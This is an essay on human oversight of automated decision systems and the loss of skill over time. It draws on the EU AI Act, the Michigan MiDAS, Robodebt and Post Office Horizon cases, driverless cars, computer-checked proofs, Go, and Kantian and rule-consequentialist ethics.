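The European Union's AI Act has two main provisions on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 mostly covers design, requiring suppliers to build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the system. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

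Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits, so these duties would cover the benefits office if its software counts as AI.

Neither duty applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed both articles without changing their wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new date for standalone systems. *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, by Danish Standards, gives that date and the one for systems built into products.

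| High-risk system | When the oversight duties apply |
|---|---|
| Standalone systems, such as software that decides benefit claims | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems built into certain products | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use before the relevant date | Only if their design changes significantly after it |
| Systems already in use that are intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest, or sooner if their design changes significantly |

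Where other product law gives at least equivalent protection, the amendments also let the European Commission limit the requirements of Article 14 for systems built into products, but not those of Article 26.

As Gan and Gan point out, the Act does not specify how overseers stay competent. Neither article sets an interval for refresher training, a minimum amount of practice or a retest with the system switched off. A regulator could reasonably argue that Article 26 imposes a continuing duty, since an office whose reviewers have lost the necessary competence is no longer assigning oversight to competent people. But if the office never measures their competence, it may not know it is breaking the rule, and a regulator would struggle to prove the breach.

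Article 27 of the Act comes closer to requiring a later check. Before public bodies first use a high-risk system, they must assess its effects on people's rights, and the assessment must describe the human oversight. They must update it if they consider that something in it has changed, but they could easily overlook a decline in human review.

The Act's general duty on staff knowledge has become weaker. Article 4 used to require organisations to do their best to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Since July 2026 it has required them only to support the development of that understanding, and it expressly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. According to the amending regulation, the old duty did not suit every organisation and burdened small firms in particular. Article 26 still requires competent overseers for high-risk systems, and the Commission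 must issue guidelines on how to apply it, which could recommend regular testing.

The delay matters more when the skill fades over time. If the benefits office introduced its software today and never significantly changed the design, the Act would not require the office to have competent overseers until August 2030. By then, some of its reviewers might never have decided a claim by hand.

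## What went wrong when governments automated decisions about benefits and debts?

Michigan let a computer system accuse people of unemployment fraud between 2013 and 2015. Australia used a crude calculation to claim money back from welfare recipients from 2015 to 2019. In England and Wales, a legal presumption that computers work properly, adopted in 2000, helped the Post Office convict hundreds of innocent people. In Michigan and Australia, the rule was bad from its first day, and staff who had kept their ability to check the machine would have done much the same harm by following it. It is harder to tell whether a loss of that ability contributed to the British convictions.

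### How Michigan accused 40,000 people

Before Michigan's unemployment agency automated, the state's auditor found that mistakes and fraud at the agency had cost $260 million as claims poured in during the Great Recession, according to Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011). The agency also owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. It hired contractors to build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to check whether people qualified for benefits and to look for fraud.

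MiDAS cost $47 million and went live in October 2013. A state report described it as designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The system searched claims going back as far as 2007, decided who had committed fraud, and set the penalty, which could be four times the disputed sum. The state collected the penalty by taking people's wages and tax refunds.

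The agency later reviewed roughly 50,000 fraud findings against about 40,000 people. Most of the figures below come from its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The 93 per cent error rate comes from an initial state review described in Hector's *State settles lawsuit over false unemployment fraud claims*.

| Who made the finding | Cases | Share that the review found wrong |
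|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | More than 20,000 | 93% |
| MiDAS, with some staff involvement | About 28,000 | 47.5% of the 14,454 reviewed by May 2017 |

The state accused 40,000 people, and some of the findings held up, though Carr and others describe all 40,000 as wrongly accused. A reversal also doesn't prove that someone was innocent. In 72 per cent of the reversals in the second group, the agency had used a faulty method to work out when people earned their wages, and it dropped the finding unless the employer could supply weekly figures.

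The method averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for five weeks, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining eight weeks of the quarter. Averaging spreads her $6,500 across all 13 weeks at $500 a week, so she appears to have worked during the eight weeks for which she truthfully reported no wages. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this use of averaging.

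Staff had some part in all of these cases, but a caseworker who applies the averaging method correctly gets the same wrong answer as the computer. The error rate was much lower where staff were involved, perhaps because they caught some mistakes or handled different kinds of case. Either way, this supports Green's warning that human oversight can leave an algorithm's faults in place.

MiDAS also lacked information that claimants had already given the agency. Records obtained by the Detroit Free Press suggest that some data became corrupted or disappeared when the agency moved it from a 30-year-old mainframe, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. Some letters and faxes went into a separate archive that MiDAS couldn't read. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, told the agency that he had quit his job, and it refused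 him benefits for that reason. MiDAS then accused him of fraud, apparently without access to what he had said.

### Would a first-year review have caught it?

Michigan's rule relied on complete records, a sound way of assigning wages to weeks, and claimants learning of an accusation in time to contest it. All three were missing or badly deficient early on. In April 2016 the state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

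There is little sign that deskilling caused the harm. The agency put trained staff back in charge of fraud findings in August 2015, after 22 months, and reviewed more than 20,000 of the computer's decisions in 2016. It apparently still had people who could judge a fraud case, or could train them fairly quickly. The agency may have lacked staff time more than skill. In May 2014 it had assigned two people to earned-income cases transferred from the old system, and by September old cases made up a third of its workload. Even a skilled caseworker could do little with some of these cases because the original documents no longer existed.

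A review in the first year could easily have caught the problem. In April 2014, about seven months after the launch, a judge blamed a "glitch" in MiDAS when he threw out the finding against Kester. In July, a second judge found that the system had failed to read claimants' information. An experienced caseworker who re-decided ten randomly chosen findings made by MiDAS alone would probably have found about nine of them wrong.

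But not every kind of review would have helped. Consultants who reported on MiDAS in May and September 2014 mentioned the data problems but mostly praised its efficiency. According to a 2016 news report in the AI Incident Database, a fund made up mostly of fraud penalties grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $155 million. A manager who judged the system by the money it collected might have thought it was catching fraud very well.

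### What happened after people took over again

In January 2017 the governor signed a law banning fraud findings without human verification (Associated Press, 2017). The agency had already stopped making such findings, so the law mainly prevented it from starting again. A federal judge also halted collection from people accused during the MiDAS period until staff had reviewed each case. In January 2024 a judge gave final approval to a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people in a separate lawsuit, according to Bridge Michigan.

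Requiring human review by law did not give the agency the staff to do it. When claims surged during the pandemic, the agency took on thousands of workers and failed to do proper background checks on more than 5,500 of them, according to WKAR's *State audit finds unemployment agency practices made it vulnerable to fraud* (2022). A December 2023 audit found that the agency, which had earlier accused innocent people, had made more than $245 million in potentially improper payments to people who were dead, in prison or in nursing homes.

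The agency recorded 2.1 million fraud investigations between January 2020 and December 2022 and closed 72.7 per cent of them, still relying partly on rules built into MiDAS, Michigan Capitol Confidential reported. The 2017 law doesn't necessarily prevent this, because closing an investigation isn't the same as finding somebody guilty of fraud.

These audits do not show that automation eroded the agency's skills. The auditor had already found missed fraud and overpayments during an earlier surge in claims, before MiDAS existed. The agency argued in *Audit of unemployment claims processing ignores context, reforms* (2023) that lawmakers of both parties had urged it to get money out quickly during the pandemic. The agency would have needed a record of how accurately its staff decided cases before 2013 and after 2015 to separate deskilling from understaffing.

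### Australia's Robodebt

Australia made a similar mistake with averages on a national scale. Welfare recipients had to report their income every fortnight. Under the scheme known as Robodebt, the Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly income from tax records by 26. If the result didn't match what the person had reported, the system raised a debt automatically, as Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* explains. Someone who earned $26,000 in six months of work and then spent six months on benefits would seem to have earned $1,000 in every fortnight of unemployment.

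Before Robodebt, staff looked into mismatches individually and could ask an employer for payroll records. The new calculation skipped the essential step of finding out when the person had earned the money. People who wanted to dispute a debt had to work this out themselves, and since the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, some would have needed years-old payslips. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*.

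In July 2023, a Royal Commission, a formal public inquiry, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The rule relied on two assumptions that were false when the scheme began: that annual income was a fair guide to fortnightly income, and that the law allowed the government to treat it as one.

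The government had people who could see the problem. According to Information Age, it was known that raising debts in this way was illegal. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an Australian regulator's summary, notes that the scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, tribunals struck down the use of averaging in many individual cases and several oversight bodies held inquiries, but the scheme continued until 2019.

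Renée Leon, a former head of the Department of Human Services, told the Royal Commission that the minister, Stuart Robert, at first dismissed her calls to end the scheme, the Goulburn Post reported. Robert said he had worked hard to get legal advice and close the scheme down.

A competent lawyer reviewing the scheme in its first year, or anyone who compared a sample of debts with payslips, would have found the fault. That might not have stopped the scheme, because later criticism and tribunal decisions didn't stop it for years. Stopping it required someone with the authority and willingness to act on what people already knew. Four and a half years of automatic debts could also have left investigators out of practice, but that would not explain the fault, because the method was unlawful from the start.

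One lawyer summarised the message of the Royal Commission's report as "There should have been a human in the loop", according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Michigan's experience suggests that a human in the loop is not enough if that person has to use the same average. The Commission went further, recommending that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek review, and that departments explain the process in plain language and make the underlying rules and algorithms available to independent experts. An outsider could easily have challenged a published rule to divide by 26. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle, according to Services Australia.

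### Britain's presumption that computers work

The Post Office used accounting software called Horizon in its branches. When Horizon showed money missing, the Post Office often prosecuted the sub-postmaster who ran the branch. Faults in the software had created false shortfalls. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* reports more than 900 wrongful prosecutions, and many of the people convicted went to prison.

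These cases differ from the benefits systems because prosecutors, lawyers and judges took part in every conviction. But the courts had in effect delegated to the software the question of whether its own figures were right. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a computer-produced document was admissible only if the party using it showed that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended abolishing this requirement in 1997. From 2000, courts presumed that a computer had been working correctly unless there was evidence otherwise (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

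There were sensible reasons for the change. The Law Commission concluded that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. Most computer records are accurate, and proving this in every case takes up court time. Thimbleby explains in *Law reform driven by understanding computers* that people naturally expect machines as impressive as computers to be reliable, and that the presumption speeds up litigation by avoiding technical arguments. The prosecution still had to prove that the software had worked if a defendant showed that it might have been faulty.

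The safeguard therefore relied on the defendant's ability to find evidence of a fault. Without such evidence, the prosecution didn't have to prove that Horizon worked. A sub-postmaster could see that the balance was wrong but couldn't inspect the software that produced it, and the Post Office and Fujitsu, which supplied the software, held much of the relevant evidence. Answering a House of Lords debate on the presumption in February 2026, the justice minister Baroness Levitt accepted that it could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants", according to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026).

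### Was the presumption bad from the start?

A sub-postmaster with no access to Horizon's software was no better placed to examine it in 2000 than in 2010. Lord Arbuthnot, who campaigned for the sub-postmasters, told the House of Lords that Parliament repealed section 69 partly because the Post Office wanted easier prosecutions.

Software later became more complex, and computer evidence spread into almost every kind of criminal case. Much of this would have happened under any rule of evidence. But the presumption meant that prosecutors no longer had to show routinely that their systems worked, so they and the courts may have had less practice at examining the question. That would be a form of deskilling, though the Horizon cases don't measure it.

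The old rule may not have protected people well either. Lord Beamish, another campaigner, told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. She had just learned that her conviction had been overturned. He blamed a belief that the computer had to be right. If he was right, courts could trust computers too much even when the law required proof that they were working properly.

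A first-year review would probably have missed the problem. Few Horizon cases would have reached court by then, and a low number of successful challenges could have meant either that the computers were reliable or that defendants couldn't prove otherwise. Reviewers would have learned more by asking which documents a defendant needed for a challenge, who held them, and whether the court would order their release.

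### Attempts to change the presumption

Experts gave the Ministry of Justice proposals for reforming the rules on computer evidence in November 2020, and IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020) announced their publication. The ministry opened a call for evidence in January 2025. It suggested that any change should cover only evidence generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of automated fraud detection, and should exclude text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings.

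In February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would restore section 69. Levitt replied that such a broad change could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would cover messages, medical records and driving-licence printouts as well as complicated accounting systems. She saw a stronger case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence, but would not promise one by the bill's next stage. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Later that month another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence* reports.

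Levitt's objection has some force, but it also shows how a delegation rule can become harder to reverse. The courts have built up an enormous caseload that depends on accepting most computer evidence without proof, and as it grows, starting to check again would take more work. Baroness Kidron, who supported the amendment, argued instead that the prevalence of computer evidence gives the law more reason to test it.

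A narrower rule might avoid some of the cost. In the same debate, Lord Russell quoted the Law Society, which represents solicitors, as saying that reliability should be shown through assurance, regular review and disclosure of technical standards. A court could then rely on recent checks of a system instead of assessing its reliability from scratch in every trial, although defendants would still need access to the records of faults in their own cases.

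The Department for Work and Pensions, which runs Britain's benefits system, prosecuted about 100 sub-postmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026). The government announced a review of these cases in February 2025. On 26 November 2026, members of Parliament tabled a motion, *Prosecutions of postmasters review* (2026), complaining that the government had still not appointed an independent reviewer.

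## When is losing a skill an acceptable price?

A delegation rule can be good even if it erodes a skill, because maintaining the skill takes time and money. If every caseworker at the benefits office spent one day a week deciding claims by hand, families would wait longer for their money, and the office might never need the skill.

Everyone already lives without most skills. Airline passengers can't fly the plane, and few people in cities could grow enough food to last a year. They rely on pilots and farmers, and use the time they save to get good at something else. If machines took over the farming, city dwellers would be no worse at growing food than they are now. In *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling*, Belshaw (2026) asks whether someone who gives up long division for a calculator has been deskilled or, more favorably, has "unlearned" something. Belshaw uses "unlearned" only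 when people choose to give up a skill that no longer has any value to them.

Ellington (2000), in *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes*, pooled 53 studies comparing pupils taught with and without calculators. On tests taken without calculators, weaker pupils who had been taught with them were 0.30 standard deviations better at basic operations, and pupils of all abilities who had been taught with them were 0.12 standard deviations better at solving problems. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, cite two other meta-analyses, of 79 and 54 studies, which also found that calculators improved pupils' skills overall.

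The strongest pupils may be an exception. Ellington found that they were 0.31 standard deviations worse at unaided computation after using calculators, but the studies' results varied too much to test whether this was due to chance. The calculators also supplemented ordinary lessons, so pupils presumably kept doing some sums by hand, and few studies tested them again later. The evidence shows that calculators do little harm when pupils also practise by hand, but not that children can safely skip learning arithmetic.

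Generative AI may be different. Margondai and colleagues point out that earlier tools took over storage and calculation but left people to compose their own thoughts, whereas generative AI can compose them too. They consider this a hypothesis with only limited support so far.

### When the system is safer than people

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers on similar streets. That is 82 per cent lower, or an estimated 841 fewer injury crashes over that distance.

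These are the company's own figures, and it acknowledges that no perfect comparison exists. For example, it raised the human crash rate to allow for crashes that drivers never report to the police, though without that adjustment the reduction would still be roughly 74 per cent. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, an analysis by the American road-safety institute IIHS, reached the same conclusion from about 50 million driverless miles.

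If the system is this much safer, a human driver is a poor fallback. Suppose driverless cars drove 99 of every 100 miles in these cities, and people with almost no practice drove the remaining mile when the cars were out of service. There would still be fewer injury crashes than if people did all the driving, unless these unpracticed drivers crashed more than 80 times as often as today's drivers. Making people drive regularly to stay in practice would cause about three extra injury crashes for every million miles of practice.

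This calculation counts only crashes, not the harm that would follow if ambulances and food deliveries stopped because nobody could drive. It also relies on an average for city streets, since Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026 after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, Fortune reported. Waymo said there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year, but its cars kept running on city streets.

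The pause caused limited disruption because passengers could take a slower route or find a human driver. If hardly anyone could drive, barring driverless cars from freeways would have closed the freeways to almost everyone, and the state would have found it much harder to act. Even if human drivers are worse than the system on average, they make it possible to switch the system off.

### Letting machines check the work

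People might also be able to give up some oversight skill if machines can do the checking. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large class of symmetries. The human proof is about 15,000 pages long and was written by roughly 100 mathematicians. In *Big mathematics*, Remmert and Waldecker use the history of that proof to examine the roles of trust and consensus in mathematics.

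According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), staff directed dozens of AI agents, which took 24 days to rewrite the proof in a language called Lean. The result is 43.1 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 60 working years to read it.

Nobody has to read a whole Lean proof to know that it is valid. Lean's core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules and rejects any step that doesn't, however convincing it looks and whoever wrote it.

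The work also uncovered mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, but Axiom had to resolve 34 notable departures from the published record. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for one important step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and say they proved the theorem a different way.

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a statement, but people still have to judge whether the statement means what mathematicians intended. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives a short statement of the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but that statement depends on separate definitions of every family of groups and of 26 exceptional groups. If a mistake in the definition of "simple" meant that no group could satisfy it, Lean would accept a proof of the theorem even though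 the theorem would be worthless.

A reviewer must also check what the proof assumes. Van Doorn wanted only to state the theorem, so his project included an axiom that let him leave out proofs. Anyone who used that axiom in a finished proof could "prove" anything.

A team led from Tsinghua University has been formalizing parts of the same classification. The Chinese news report *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026) lists the team's four main technical problems, including how to judge whether the computer version was faithful to the original text. The team's system passes doubtful cases to a person. Machine checking therefore greatly reduces how much an expert has to read, but the expert still needs to know the subject.

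Many tasks are harder than mathematics to check this way. Software could verify that every benefit award follows from the rules in the program, but not that those rules match the law or that a payslip is genuine. Australia's Robodebt calculations would have passed a perfect arithmetic check, because the error was in the method.

### Go players after AlphaGo

A system that outperforms people can also improve their skills. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program by Google DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and similarly strong programs soon became available to the public. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used one of these programs to grade 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They compared the player's chance of winning after each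 move with the chance after the program's preferred move. The quality of play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

The players could have improved just by memorising the program's moves, so Shin and colleagues looked for improvement where memorising would not help much. They found it in moves that differed from the program's first choice, in replies to opponents who had departed from the program's line, and in moves 21 to 50. By move 21, nearly every game had reached a sequence that nobody had played before.

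*How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, an essay by a Go teacher, argues that players improved only in the first 60 moves, where they can imitate AI play they have memorised, and not in the later moves that usually decide the game. Shin and colleagues examined only the first 60 moves, so their study can't show whether later moves improved too. Their tests may also miss some memorisation, because a player can learn a pattern for one corner of the board and use it in an otherwise new game.

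Players changed their corner patterns after strong programs became available. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied the first eight moves in each corner in professional games from 2003 to 2021. The share of the four most common patterns rose from between 8 and 13 per cent of the total before the programs to 37 per cent afterwards. The new patterns were better balanced between the two players, but professionals played more alike. The strongest players changed the most, and Choi and colleagues suggest that learning from a program that doesn't explain its moves takes considerable skill.

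A Go teacher saw much less learning at an online school, and estimates that about half its students had used AI in at least one practice game. Those students said they were in control and improving, but the teacher thinks they were mostly copying. Professionals have to play important games without help, so they have a strong reason to learn what the program shows them. The Go evidence suggests that AI can improve people's performance, at least in the opening, if they still have to do the task themselves.

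### Why a machine is not just another specialist

Society relies on thousands of farmers, who make different mistakes in different fields, whereas copies of the same program can all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten benefits offices decide claims by hand, and each closes on 1 per cent of days for unrelated reasons. They would almost never all close on the same day. If they all relied on one program that failed on 1 per cent of days, they would all stop deciding claims together on three or four days a year.

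Keeping a different program as a backup helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses. The American player Kellin Pelrine beat two top Go programs with the same strategy, according to ZME Science's *AI humiliated the world's Go champions now humans are making a comeback*.

Human specialists also pass on their skills. Passengers don't need to know how to fly because pilots train other pilots. If planes flew themselves and airlines stopped employing pilots, few people would have a reason to learn, and eventually nobody could teach them. Hobbyists might preserve some of the skill, as people still play Go, but a weekend pilot can't land an airliner. The specialisation argument is therefore much weaker when no specialists remain, even if most people notice no difference.

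Someone also has to judge how well the automated system does the job. Belshaw observes that AI tends to impress people most outside their own field, because they usually need a skill themselves to judge whether AI has used it well. They need it less when the results are easy to see. A statistician who has never driven can compare crash rates, but finding out how many claims a benefits office wrongly refused requires someone who can decide a claim.

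### Conditions for a harmless loss

Losing a skill does not harm a delegation rule that meets three conditions. These conditions do not take into account whether some skills, such as moral judgment, are worth having for their own sake.

| Condition | Easy case | Hard case |
|---|---|---|
| If the system fails, something that doesn't share the fault can do the job. | A taxi passenger whose driverless car breaks down can call a human driver. | The benefits office has a second program, but both programs misread the same new law. |
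| People can tell whether the system is working without using the lost skill. | A shopkeeper can check a calculator against another one. | A clinic can't tell whether an AI system missed a growth unless a skilled doctor looks again. |
| If people want to take the work back, they can relearn it before serious harm occurs. | An adult can relearn long division from a school textbook. | The accountants at AccComp took about two years to improve clearly, and families can't wait that long for benefits. |

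Some of the hard cases could meet some of the conditions. The benefits office could meet the first by having a separate team write the second program directly from the law and testing both programs on difficult claims. The clinic could compare cancer rates years later, but by then mistakes might have harmed many patients. The benefits office could also meet the third condition without keeping every caseworker in practice, if a small group could run the essential payments by hand while others relearned the job.

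Losing a skill may still be acceptable when one of these conditions isn't met. A city might reasonably accept an occasional day without transport in return for 82 per cent fewer injury crashes. But then it matters who makes the decision and who is harmed by it. Belshaw credits Harry Braverman, who wrote about deskilling in the 1970s, with the point that people who choose to give up a skill are in a very different position from workers whose managers automate it without their consent. Someone who stops doing long division chooses to, but at the benefits office managers make the choice, caseworkers lose the skill, and families go without money if the software fails.

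## How do moral theories judge a rule over its whole course?

The managers who adopt the benefits office's software may have retired by the time anyone needs the skills it replaced. Suppose their rule is to let the software decide whenever it decides better, while staying able to correct it. The rule would probably do well on an adoption test, which is based on a rule's effects at the start, because the caseworkers can still spot a bad decision. It might do badly on a steady-state test, which is based on the condition a rule finally settles into, because by then nobody may be able to correct the software. A whole-course assessment counts the effects in every period, including the years in between. The main moral theories have implications for which periods matter and whose losses count.

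### Kant and the world where everyone delegates

Immanuel Kant held that you should act only on a maxim that you could at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an action, including its purpose. Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when a maxim fails this test. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, defends the "practical contradiction" reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once it became everyone's standard way of pursuing that purpose. In Kant's example, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he can't. His lie works only because most people are honest. If everyone short of money lied this way, lenders would laugh at such promises and he would get no loan.

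A caseworker's maxim might be to delegate every claim that the software decides better, so that claims are decided well and she can still correct the software. This works while other people still decide claims by hand, because she can ask one of them when an award looks odd. If delegating has been standard procedure everywhere for years, there may be nobody to ask, and she may have lost her own skill too. She would then have defeated part of her own purpose, because she could no longer correct the software. Korsgaard describes cheating in an entrance exam as "essentially parasitic on the existence of another method", and delegating without practice can depend in the same way on people who still do the work by hand. The accountants at AccComp could call in consultants who still understood the work, which would have been impossible if everyone had stopped doing it.

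Kant's test can detect this loss of skill because it concerns a world where the maxim is already standard procedure. In his example of false promises, the failure takes time because lenders have to learn that borrowers are lying. But the test reveals little about the years before a rule's full effects appear. A rule that fails after two years and one that fails after two centuries can get the same verdict, and the benefit to families who received their money sooner in the meantime doesn't affect it.

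The result also depends on which reading of Kant is right. On the "logical contradiction" reading, a maxim fails if the action would become inconceivable once everyone adopted the maxim. Delegation passes, because offices could keep handing claims to software forever. Kleingeld (2023), in *A Defense and Development of the Volitional Self-Contradiction Interpretation*, asks whether a person can, without contradiction, will both to act on the maxim herself and that it become a universal law. The caseworker's maxim seems to fail this test too, since she wills both to stay able to correct the software and a world in which she can't.

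The office could avoid this by dropping the second half of its rule, the stated purpose of staying able to correct the software, and letting the software decide whenever it decides better. But Kant has another argument, about a man who neglects his talents. He thought a rational being necessarily wants to develop its capacities because they serve "all sorts of possible purposes". The duty to develop them leaves people free to choose which talents to develop and how much, so someone who forgets how to work out a benefit award and learns the violin has not obviously violated it. The argument has more force for the ability to decide whether to keep delegating, because people who lose that ability are less free to choose anything else.

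One objection to the Kantian argument is that it rests on contingent facts. Universal delegation defeats the caseworker's purpose only if disuse destroys the ability to correct the software, and the evidence for that is uneven. If working on the doubtful claims keeps caseworkers competent, the same maxim passes. A Kantian can reply that the example of the false promise also depends on the contingent fact that lenders notice when borrowers don't repay. That seems right, but it means the test's result is no more certain than the evidence about skills.

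The rule also seems too easy to rescue. The office could require caseworkers to decide every twentieth claim unaided. If that is enough practice, their skill survives and the contradiction disappears. Olson (2026) warns in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* that people can tailor a maxim by adding conditions until it gets the verdict they want. But a practice clause, unlike a clause limiting the maxim to people born on a Tuesday, changes what everybody does and removes the cause of the failure.

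Kant's account of willing suggests that the office needed such a clause anyway. On Korsgaard's reading, a person who wills an end, rather than merely wishing for it, commits herself to taking the necessary means. If caseworkers need practice to stay able to correct the software, an office that promises to keep that ability but schedules no practice is only wishing for it, which is irrational even if no other office does the same.

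### Hooker, Mulgan and the third generation

John Stuart Mill thought that Kant had found no real contradiction in immoral rules, and had shown only that nobody would choose the consequences of everyone adopting them. Rule consequentialists use such consequences to judge rules instead of separate acts, which helps here because each act of delegation can look harmless. A caseworker would not lose her skill by handing over one claim, but she might by handing over thousands.

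The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule Consequentialism* (2003) gives the formulation associated with the philosopher Brad Hooker, in which an act is wrong if and only if the best code of rules prohibits it. The best code is the one that would have the greatest expected value if "the overwhelming majority of people in each new generation" accepted it. A code's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Hooker takes an overwhelming majority to be about 90 per cent, which leaves room for rules about dealing with people who reject the code.

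The calculation includes the burden of teaching the code. Suppose a simple code would be worth n once people accepted it, and a more demanding one would be worth n + 5. If the burden of teaching them is 1 and 7, the simple code is worth n − 1 overall and the demanding one n − 2, so the simple code is better. A practice requirement makes a code more demanding in this way, because every generation bears the burden of teaching it.

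Hooker's theory includes the burden of teaching a moral code to children who don't have one yet, but not the burden of changing adults' minds. Otherwise, the difficulty of changing the minds of people raised with sexist views would be a reason to keep sexist rules. This exclusion is sensible for choosing a moral code, but an assessment of an office's rule over its whole course should include burdens such as retraining the present staff.

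*How should utilitarians think about the future?* (Mulgan, 2017) makes "What moral code should we teach the next generation?" the central question. Mulgan ranks moral outlooks by the expected value of trying to teach them, allowing for the limits on what people can learn, as Sauchelli (2025) explains in *Rule Consequentialism and Demandingness*. This matters here because a rule can be much easier to teach than the skill it requires.

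Suppose three generations of caseworkers follow the delegation rule. The first decided claims by hand before the software arrived and can easily correct it. The second learns from the first what a wrong award looks like and catches the familiar errors. The third learns the rule from people who never decided a claim by hand. When the law changes and the software misapplies it, the third generation believes that it should correct the software but can't tell which decisions are wrong.

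The values below are invented. They cover everyone affected in each generation, after subtracting the costs of teaching and practice.

| Arrangement | First generation | Second generation | Third generation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No regular practice | 10 | 9 | 2 | 21 |
| Practice from the start | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Practice from the second generation | 10 | 8 | 8 | 26 |
| Practice from the third generation | 10 | 9 | 1 | 20 |

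The last arrangement does worst because the third generation would have to reconstruct the work from old files before it could practise.

If the office considers only the first generation, it will choose no practice, by 10 to 8. If it repeats the test for the next two generations, it will choose no practice both times, by 9 to 8 and then by 2 to 1. Each choice is the best one for that generation, but the office ends up with a total of 21, when it could have had 24 or 26.

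A moral theory must count a rule's effects on later generations, because reassessing the rule more often is not enough. Hooker's formulation requires this if expected value covers every generation that accepts the code. Practice in every generation is then better than practice in none, by 24 to 21. Asking Mulgan's question afresh in each generation could do even better, because the first generation could learn one rule and the second another. But that works only if each generation counts the effects on all later ones, and if the second starts practising while people who know the work can still teach it.

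The invented values also assume that losing the skill does serious harm. If the software were so reliable that the third generation got 9 without practice, the total would be 28, and requiring practice would be a waste. The totals would also depend on whether the office decides to count later benefits for less than earlier ones.

### Judging a rule by a world that may never exist

If we judge a rule by imagining that nearly everyone follows it, we may choose one that works badly when fewer people do. The British philosopher Derek Parfit used pacifism as an example. If everyone refused to use violence, the world would be peaceful, but if some people are violent, a pacifist can't protect their victims. Hooker tries to deal with this by assuming that 90 per cent of people accept a rule, rather than everyone.

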